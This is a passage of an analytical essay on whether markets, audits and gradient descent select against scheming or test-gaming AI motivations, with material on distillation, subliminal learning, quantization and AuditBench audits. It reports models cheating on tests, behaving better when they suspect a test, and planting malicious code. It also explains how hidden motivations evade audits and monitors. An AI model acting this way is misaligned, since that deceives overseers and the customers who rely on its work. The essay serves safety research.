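4. The developer puts the student on sale.

With full probabilities, the student's error on one token is

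$$L = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. The formula contains only outputs. If a task-driven teacher and a scheming teacher gave identical outputs on every prompt, they would produce exactly the same student from the same starting weights.

Distillation could therefore remove a hidden motivation by accident. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on abilities. Developers sometimes train a model to stop showing dangerous knowledge, but a few steps of further training can bring it back, so the model must still hold the knowledge in some form. When Lee and colleagues trained a student with random starting weights to imitate such a model, the student learned the wanted behaviour but not the suppressed ability. They also developed a variant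 that needs less compute, in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with partly scrambled weights.

A fresh student model might not pick up a scheming teacher model's purpose if that purpose never affected the teacher's answers to the developer's prompts. This is probably the most promising way for cost pressure to improve motivations. But the student can also miss anything else the prompts fail to bring out, including good behaviour in rare situations. If the teacher writes about its purpose in its reasoning and the developer trains on that text, the student will learn to write about it too.

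### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The result depends heavily on the student's starting weights. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning, later published in *Nature*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure for three open models. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They delete any answer that refers to owls, then train a student on the rest. For comparison, they train a second student on numbers from a model that wasn't given the instruction.

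If the student then also prefers owls, subliminal learning has occurred. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that people can't see the pattern by reading the data. Deleting suspicious examples therefore doesn't reliably prevent subliminal learning.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the student starts from weights $\theta$ and the teacher has weights $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small and includes the love of owls. On any set of prompts, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, so

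$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. The student won't necessarily pick up every trait, since the step may bring it closer to the teacher in other respects. The argument fails for a student with unrelated weights, because the same change to its weights would have a different effect.

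Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that the effect doesn't appear when teacher and student come from different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a newer finding by Draganov and colleagues that traits can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of topics. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found the effect brittle, but its own tests with 30 traits found that traits related to the teacher's also pass to the student. A developer who checked only for the teacher's known traits could miss the related ones.

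Distillation can preserve or remove a hidden trait, depending partly on whether the student model starts as a copy of the current model or from scratch, a choice customers never see. A copy trained on the current model's outputs may keep traits that a student trained from scratch would probably lose. Starting from scratch takes much more training, so in this case saving money on development may help the hidden trait survive.

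### Pruning and quantization

A company can also make an existing model cheaper to run by quantising it or pruning it (deleting some of its weights). Sara Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 that pruning an image classifier could barely change its overall accuracy while concentrating the new errors on a small set of unusual images.

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar finding for language models. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization can switch between 5% and 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy drops by less than 2%, because the changes mostly cancel out. If 40 of 1,000 answers become wrong and 30 become right, 7% of the answers have changed but accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The paper also cites Hua and colleagues, who found the same pattern for social bias in 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased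 and unbiased, while overall bias scores barely changed. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes evidence that quantization can weaken safety training too, even when the model remains good at predicting text. In one study it cites, quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. So quantization can bring back a suppressed ability that distillation, another way of saving money, would not pass on to a fresh student.

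How a company prunes a model greatly affects the model's safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) protects the parts of a network that help it refuse harmful requests, and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than an ordinary pruning method with the same amount of computation. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead aims to delete the weights behind unsafe responses. Removing 3% of the weights in a single pass made the model only modestly safer and ruined its usefulness, but removing them gradually worked better. A developer that knows which weights affect safety can therefore make a model both safer and cheaper to run, but it has little reason to try if customers compare only price and accuracy.

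### Motivations that need extra thought

A defender of the commercial argument could still say that bad motivations take more thought. A task-driven assistant only has to work out how to do the job, while a scheming assistant also has to work out whether doing it well serves its purpose. In training the answer is nearly always yes, so pressure to save tokens should favour assistants that skip this step. A purpose that the assistant never consults might then gradually disappear.

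A scheming assistant can keep its purpose without reasoning about it on every request, just as someone who works only for the money doesn't think about their salary before answering every email. If good work has always served that purpose, the assistant can do it out of habit and reconsider only when something suggests an unusual opportunity. Suppose it reconsiders in one request out of 10,000 and uses 500 tokens to do so. That averages 0.05 tokens per request, or 0.0025% of a 2,000-token output. Noticing the opportunity may take no extra tokens, because it can happen within the forward pass.

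A model can do only so much by habit, because a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers and can carry out only so many steps in sequence. Complicated plans probably need written steps, just as long multiplication did in the simulated token market. A strict limit on reasoning could therefore make a scheming assistant much worse at scheming, even if it kept the same goal. That would be a benefit, but customers who want a model to plan a large software project have to pay for long reasoning, which the model could also use to make other plans.

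Pressure to save tokens also affects the thinking behind good behaviour. An assistant may need to work out what a user really meant, or whether a harmless-looking request is dangerous, and a length penalty discourages that thinking too. The fall in Qwen3-8B's safe responses after L1 training may be an example. Whether a penalty hurts good or bad motivations more depends on which of them need more written reasoning in the training tasks. A ratings-driven assistant that games a test may need less reasoning than one that fixes the program properly.

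## Different motivations behind the same behaviour

The three coding assistants are hard to tell apart by price or token count. Customers could still distinguish them if the assistants behaved differently where customers look. How likely that is depends on what each motivation leads a model to do during training and use.

### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model is a method for predicting which motivations a selection process will favour. A pattern inside an AI model has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it, and it is fit if the actions it favours cause it to keep or gain influence. For a coding assistant, the causes run roughly like this:

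1. The assistant takes an action, such as editing a program.
2. The action affects how many tests the program passes and how highly a person or another model rates the work.
3. The test results and ratings determine the reward.
4. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions, which gives them more influence in the model that the company releases.
5. The released model affects the world, for example by gaining control of more computing power over the next ten years.

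A motivation's goal can lie anywhere in this chain. Three kinds of motivation can all be as fit as possible, even though they have quite different goals.

A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at whatever directly causes it to be kept and used. The ratings-driven assistant is a fitness-seeker as long as ratings decide the reward. A schemer aims at something in step 5 and can reach it only through the earlier steps, so it also tries to earn a high reward. The third kind of model has a mixture of narrow drives. It might have one drive to make tests pass, another to write in the tone raters like, and a habit of closing every bracket. No single drive would earn the highest reward, but together they could produce the same actions as a fitness-seeker on every training task.

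The three kinds of model may behave very differently after training. A fitness-seeker would probably keep seeking approval or reward wherever it could. A schemer would seek power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. A mixture could do nearly anything, depending on its drives. Mixtures also tend to do worse on unfamiliar tasks, because they may have no drive that applies, whereas a model that aims at reward can work out what would earn it. Training on a wide range of tasks therefore puts mixtures at a disadvantage, but training with only a few kinds of reward may not.

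The chain so far leaves out customers. We can add a step, "chosen by customers", between steps 4 and 5. It depends on price, brand and whatever customers notice about the work. A pattern now needs to keep customers as well as earn reward, which counts against a drive that earns reward in ways customers dislike. But it also gives the scheming assistant another reason to do good work, because losing its customers would end its deployment. A fitness-seeker that aims to stay in use has the same reason.

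Developers' tests work in a similar way. A developer can offer a model a high reward for openly bad behaviour. A model that wants only reward will accept and reveal its motivation, while a schemer that recognises the test will refuse, because accepting could stop its release. Such tests may therefore remove crude reward-seekers and leave the schemers. Schemers also have weaknesses. They may mistake a test for a real opportunity, or give up some influence to pursue their goal another way, such as by stealing a copy of their own weights.

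A fit motivation isn't necessarily the one that training produces, since inductive bias also matters and a model may never try some of the actions that would earn the most reward.

### When the reward is flawed

The three kinds do not include the task-driven assistant. The motivation that developers intend is as fit as possible only if the reward matches what they want, and small errors in the reward are enough to make another motivation fitter.

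Suppose a developer trains each assistant on 1,000 programming tasks, 20 of which have faulty tests that no correct program can pass. Each assistant solves 882 of the other 980 tasks. On the faulty ones, the task-driven assistant reports the problem and gets no reward. An assistant driven only by reward tricks the tests, so it is rewarded on 902 tasks, while the task-driven assistant is rewarded on 882. The developer could remove this advantage by repairing the tests or by rewarding accurate reports of faults, but would have to find the faulty tests first.

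Customers might correct the error if they check the work. Say a customer who doesn't check is happier with a tricked test than with an honest report, by one unit, because the job appears finished. A customer who does check is unhappier with the trick, by $k$ units. If customers check a share $c$ of such jobs, honesty pays on average when

$$c > \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

If customers mind being tricked nine times as much as they enjoy a job that appears finished, they need to check only a little over 10% of jobs. This favours the commercial argument, since occasional checks can be enough when customers care a lot about what they find.

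But the formula assumes that the assistant can't predict which jobs customers will check. Suppose they check 20% of jobs, well above the threshold, and the ratings-driven assistant recognises three quarters of those in advance and behaves honestly on them. It then tricks the tests on the 80% of jobs that nobody checks and on the 5% that customers check without its predicting it. Customers catch it in only about 6% of the jobs where it cheats, so cheating again earns it better ratings than honesty would. More skilled models will presumably get better at predicting which jobs will be checked.

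### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Nobody knows for certain what motivates a commercial model, so researchers can't use one to measure how well audits work. Instead, they train a model to have a hidden trait and see whether auditors can find it. They call this a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of these for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They chose 14 behaviours and planted each in four models. One behaviour resembles that of the ratings-driven assistant. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that only outputs the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution. Other models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or try to make users emotionally attached. The researchers taught some models with example conversations and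 others with documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess.

The planted behaviours left few signs in ordinary tests. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the finished models on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on average. On closer inspection, the models sometimes invented facts or made off-topic remarks, which the researchers would expect from this kind of training. A customer comparing scores would have seen that the three models were slightly weaker, but could not have told from the scores what else was different about them.

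The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation, write its system prompt and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal state toward honesty | 22.3% |
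| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

The last three tools use a second AI model to write varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, its success rate was no better than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored the tool. How the researchers had trained each model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

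The auditor had several advantages over a customer. It knew there was something to find, and its whole task was to find it. Its best tools use forms of prompting that ordinary chat products don't offer, and other tools need the model's weights. When the auditor could only chat with the model, which is the condition closest to a customer's, about two thirds of attempts failed.

Flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding were much easier to find. They showed up in ordinary replies, and the auditor reliably spotted them through chat alone. Customers would have a fair chance of noticing these behaviours too, though they might like some of them.

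An auditor can miss a behaviour even when better tools turn up relevant evidence. In the models that cheat on impossible programming problems, a tool for reading internal activity picked up signs related to the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating.

Human auditors had mixed results across two experiments that Sheshadri and colleagues describe. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In the other, auditors with access only to prompts and replies could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the report on that second experiment, cautions that it covered only ten models and one team of auditors, so it can't show how often such audits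 would succeed.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests one reason why success varies so much. Its AI auditor looked for planted biases. When the auditor had no access to model internals, its success rate correlated at 0.79 with how often each model put its bias into words. This kind of audit works best on models that talk about the trait in question, and a scheming assistant would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

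In at least one respect, auditing a commercial model would probably be harder than auditing the models in these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a network, while a trait that develops during normal training may be more spread out. They also planted behaviours, which by definition show up in some situation, whereas the scheming assistant could have a hidden purpose and, for years, no unusual behaviour for an auditor to trigger.

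### Faults too rare for a test

A longer test helps if bad behaviour turns up at random. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance that a test with $n$ independent items misses it completely is

$$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests, this gives:

| Number of test items | Chance of never seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
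| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

Most benchmarks have far fewer than 10,000 items, so a model with this fault will nearly always get the same result as one without it. Even if the fault never appears in 10,000 items, we can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than about three times in 10,000 requests. That limit may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but it is too high if the fault is deleting a company's records.

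Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for rare failures. In several tests of hacking skills, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have missed all three about 80% of the time.

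The search also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million isn't the rate at which the models behave this way when they have the chance, because most of those transcripts gave them no comparable opportunity. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A test that never recreates the right circumstances will miss the behaviour however long it runs, and the formula doesn't apply to it. Customers couldn't have run this search, because the transcripts came from Anthropic's own training and testing.

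### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. That assumption is becoming less safe, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models, which showed almost no such awareness a few months earlier, have nearly caught up with American ones.

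Awareness matters for selection only if it changes what a model does. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but Fable 5.2 behaved as the ratings-driven assistant would if it thought someone was about to read its code.

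OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A false description of the purpose lowered the model's score, and a true one raised it.

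The two results may be compatible, because the sentence that stopped Fable 5.2 from cheating also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model may behave better than usual if it correctly guesses the purpose of a test, and worse if it guesses wrong. Customers who rely on published safety scores can therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is.

Anthropic has tried to measure a model's awareness of being tested from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), describes how an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's safety tests. In 43% of them, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, which makes it hard to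 know how much to discount the test results.

People who agree about how models behave can still disagree about why. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that real people maintained. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5 but disagreed about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested.

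An observer learns more from bad behaviour in a suspected test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. A model that can convince itself that people aren't real might do so outside a test too.

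### What heavy use can expose

Even so, motivations that never affect behaviour would hardly matter, and different motivations that do affect it must produce different behaviour somewhere. Customers use models far more than any tester can, and for much stranger purposes. If an assistant handles ten million requests a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests will happen about 100 times a day. Customers' requests are also real, so a model that suspects a test will often be wrong. This is a strong argument that the market will eventually expose faults that appear at random and have easily visible effects.

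But the fault is spread thinly over many customers. One who makes 1,000 requests a month has about a 1% chance of encountering it that month. If customers recognise it one time in 20, only about one in 2,000 will have a reason to leave, too few to show up in sales. Customers might still expose the fault by comparing notes or talking to journalists, since five people a day would recognise it across the whole product. Most of the pressure to fix it would then come from publicity.

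Cheating can be hard to recognise even for someone looking for it. While checking Fable 5.2's work, peralice at first thought the cheating-detection software had raised false alarms, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in that account turned out to differ slightly from those in the code, and the differences mattered. A busy customer would probably have accepted the explanation.

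Heavy use reveals least about the scheming assistant, because it saves its worst behaviour for situations in which it expects to gain more than it risks. Another hundred million ordinary requests won't trigger that behaviour if none of them offers such an opportunity. More use does give it more chances to misjudge a situation and expose itself, so a clumsy schemer may well get caught. The market would then select against schemers with poor judgement, which could leave the more careful ones in use.

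### Reading a model's internals

A developer can look inside models for differences that don't show up in their outputs. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to discussions of regulation. Another, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers, in ordinary words, questions about internal activity. If such tools could identify motivations reliably, a developer could train several candidate models and release the one with the best motivations, even if all of them behaved identically.

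In principle, internal activity is also harder to fake. A scheming assistant can choose words that reassure a reader, but it probably has much less control over the calculations that produce them. This advantage may disappear if the developer trains the model against the tool's readings. Gradient descent could then favour a version of the bad motivation that the tool fails to detect, much as a length penalty can hide an influence without removing it.

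*AuditBench* reports mixed results for tools that use a model's internals. One of its behaviours is scepticism about regulating AI, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of that model, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. Across the easiest group of models, however, tools that use internals raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, they made the auditor slightly worse. The tool that pushed models toward honesty hurt the auditor's performance most, because it led many models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these.

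Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly weak auditor, and a better one might have learned more from the same readings. They found that the tools often provided relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use. This problem could shrink as AI models improve. For now, a developer who chose between models using only internal readings would make many mistakes.

Developers can combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and it discusses where each falls short. A motivation would go undetected only if all of them missed it. But if the methods share a weakness, such as depending on what the model writes, combining them helps less than their number suggests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests that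 many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Independent audits

Customers can't inspect a closed model's internals, so they would have to rely on outside audits. These audits help only if the auditors have enough access and can publish what they find.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, though it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this assessment for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't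 capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to safeguards and training, and considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. This is only mildly reassuring about motivations, since models keep becoming more capable.

The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get far less time with new models before release, while computing costs have soared.

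A pilot that begins in December 2026 will give auditors more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI. They will see the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and unpublished internal tests. Customers get none of these. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for the removal of non-public information. The pilot will assess how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, so it won't give buyers a verdict on each model's motivations.

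The usefulness of a verdict would depend on how often auditors miss a dangerous motivation. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden motivation and auditors never accuse a harmless model. If they catch 58% of the dangerous ones, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a model that passes has about a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. If they catch 22%, the average for the hardest group of models, the chance is about 8%, barely better than the 10% chance without an audit.

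The assumption about false accusations is generous. *AuditBench* planted a behaviour in every model, so it doesn't show how often the auditor would find something wrong with a harmless one. The auditor always made ten guesses, whereas a real auditor would also have to decide when to make none.

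## How gradient descent chooses among motivations that score equally

Training produces a model's motivations before any customer or auditor sees the model. Gradient descent has a large advantage over customers and auditors because it can change each weight separately, but like them, it works from behaviour. If two motivations lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same reward, so which one the model acquires depends on other features of the training procedure.

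### One update, weight by weight

In pretraining, the network gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p(v)$. If the text actually continues with token $y$, the error is $L = -\log p(y)$, and its slope for weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_v \bigl(p(v) - 1[v = y]\bigr)\, \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial w_i}$$

The term $1[v = y]$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The bracket measures how wrong the model was about each token. The last factor measures how much this weight affects that token's score, so a weight that affects none of the scores gets no correction. If the model gave the right token a probability of 30%, its bracket is −0.7, and the update pushes its score up.

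Reinforcement learning has no right answer to copy. The model takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$ and receives a reward $R$. The simplest method, the policy gradient, then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gave the action, and $b$ is the average reward for comparable attempts. An above-average reward makes the action more likely, and a below-average reward makes it less likely.

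Suppose a coding assistant cheats to make a failing test pass, an action it had given a 20% probability. Two weights contributed to that choice, one carrying a signal of 1 from a pattern for making tests pass and the other a signal of 0.1 from a pattern for finishing quickly. If the weighted signals add up to the action's score, the slope of the action's log-probability with respect to each weight is 0.8 times its signal. With a reward of 1, an average reward of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.04 and the second by 0.004. The weight for the test-passing pattern therefore rises ten times as much, even though nobody has identified either pattern.

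A company cannot work out how much each weight in a model contributed to a customer's renewal. A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information, but gradient descent uses it to adjust each weight according to that weight's contribution to the attempt.

An answer of 2,000 tokens usually gets a single reward, so training on a successful answer makes every token in it more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel, because useless tokens appear in failures too. For the same reason, training doesn't consistently make a private thought more or less likely if it occurs equally often in good and bad attempts.

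### Ties and near-ties

Two networks that give the same probability to every action in every training situation earn the same reward on average. While there is room to improve, their updates can differ, because the gradients depend on what happens inside each network. Once both earn as much as they can, the average update is zero for each, so the reward does not push either network toward the other. Similarly, a customer comparing three assistants with the same price and score can't use either to choose among them.

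*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal even when the right one scores slightly higher, if the training tasks where the two goals call for different actions are rare enough. In its example, an agent should go to the cheese, but one that wants to reach the corner usually ends up in the same place. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different actions in a fraction $\alpha$ of training tasks, having the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most $\alpha$. With one such task in 1,000, the reduction is at most 0.001.

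It proposes training against the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret in a situation is the best reward available there minus the reward it gets, and training minimizes the largest expected regret. A rare situation then counts as much as a common one, and the paper proves that this protects against the wrong goal in the setting it studies. But developers must be able to create a situation that reveals the wrong goal and score the agent's behavior there correctly. The scheming assistant's purpose might show only when it has a real chance to take control of computing power, which is hard to stage convincingly.

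### Biases and pressures that work through reward

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "inductive bias" only for whatever selects among solutions that fit the data perfectly. It distinguishes this from regularisation, which sacrifices some fit for another property. It notes that the bias in deep learning is implicit, because nobody designed the training procedure to have it.

A network with two weights and one training example shows how such a bias can arise. Let the output be $2w_1 + w_2$ and the right answer 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). Each update moves the weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because the first weight affects the output twice as much as the second, so training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 1). This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the training objective doesn't penalize large weights.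 Training that starts at (0, 4) ends at (0.4, 4.2) and still relies mostly on the second weight. The starting point also matters in real networks, though they are far more complicated.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models will fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith describes two ways gradient descent might favour a trait such as simplicity. A simpler goal might leave more weights free for useful work and so raise the reward, or gradient descent might favour simplicity even when it makes no difference to reward. The distinction matters when comparing training with markets, though Carlsmith thinks it may not matter in the end. Customers could, in principle, notice a trait that improves the work, but they couldn't notice a pure tie-breaker from the scores because it doesn't change them.

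Length penalties belong with the reward, because a model that loses points for extra reasoning was never tied with its rival.

### Simplicity

The best evidence for a particular bias concerns simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. Such a network's whole behaviour is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ possible lists. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which list, or function, each network produced. They estimated a function's complexity $K(f)$ by how far a compression method could shorten its list, and found that its probability was roughly

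$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To check that the bias was responsible, they weakened it by starting from weights with a wider spread, and performance on simple targets fell. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. Networks that classified small images showed a similar pattern.

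If functions $f_A$ and $f_B$ both fit the training data $S$ perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(f_A \mid S)}{P(f_B \mid S)} = \frac{P(f_A)}{P(f_B)}$$

When two functions fit the same examples, the data don't change their relative probability, so one that takes ten more bits to describe stays about 1,000 times less likely, however many examples they fit. Mingard and colleagues found that this calculation predicted the main patterns in what gradient descent produced.

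Later work mostly agrees that there is a bias toward simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the distribution over functions as sharply skewed toward them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which the bias was so strong that the researchers could construct noisy datasets the networks failed to learn. It also cites networks that other researchers designed to favor complexity, so the bias depends on the network's design.

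It is less clear what "simple" means. A description's length depends on the language it is written in, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any preference becomes a preference for simplicity if one gives the favoured options the shortest codes. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a related criticism of Mingard and colleagues. They suggest a link between their result and an idealised universal measure of simplicity, which the paper finds neither useful nor clearly meaningful.

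Although this is good evidence about which functions networks learn, it is weak evidence about their goals. Mingard and colleagues measured a network's answers, but two coding assistants might give the same answers for different reasons. Reinforcement learning on a language model also starts from a pretrained network, not from random weights. Nobody can calculate how many bits it takes to describe the behaviour of either the scheming assistant or the task-driven one. The researchers themselves think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which arise during training.

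Some people expect simplicity to favour schemers. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, so gradient descent could settle on a very simple one, whereas wanting to be honest and helpful is complicated. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* estimates how many weights a schemer would save. If 1% of a trillion-weight model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the network.

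Even that estimate is too high, because a schemer has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to want it. It saves only the weights that would connect this concept to its actions. Carlsmith notes that 50 bits can pick out any one of $2^{50}$ concepts, so the saving might be about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He adds that if simplicity did dominate, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because that was the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this would happen.

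### Speed and unused circuitry

A bias toward speed would disfavour schemers, since they have to work out that good behaviour serves their purpose and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith imagines a network that can do at most 10,000 calculations in sequence for each input. If a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave well, that takes up about 0.1% of the sequence, while its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both could be negligible next to ordinary accidents of training, such as when the developer decides to stop.

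The network's depth limits how many steps fit into a forward pass, and a calculation that fits takes no extra compute. A speed bias can therefore operate without affecting the reward only if gradient descent finds short calculations more easily than long ones. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for a simplicity bias.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, applies the idea to how models make decisions. Human programmers like short programs, and search, which means trying many options and keeping the best, is a short way to solve many problems. But a network can do only a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so searching uses capacity that could have gone to ready-made rules. The post therefore argues that gradient descent is unlikely to produce search except where shortcuts don't exist, as in randomly generated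 mazes. It suggests, without claiming to know, that training might instead produce a loose bundle of rules. That would favour a mixture of narrow drives over either a fitness-seeker or a schemer. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the post defines search too narrowly, because capable problem-solvers rely on general methods that are much more efficient than trying every option.

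A schemer can also avoid most of the extra reasoning by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that once the stored conclusion drives good behaviour by itself, gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that led to it. The scheming assistant would then have become more like the ratings-driven one.

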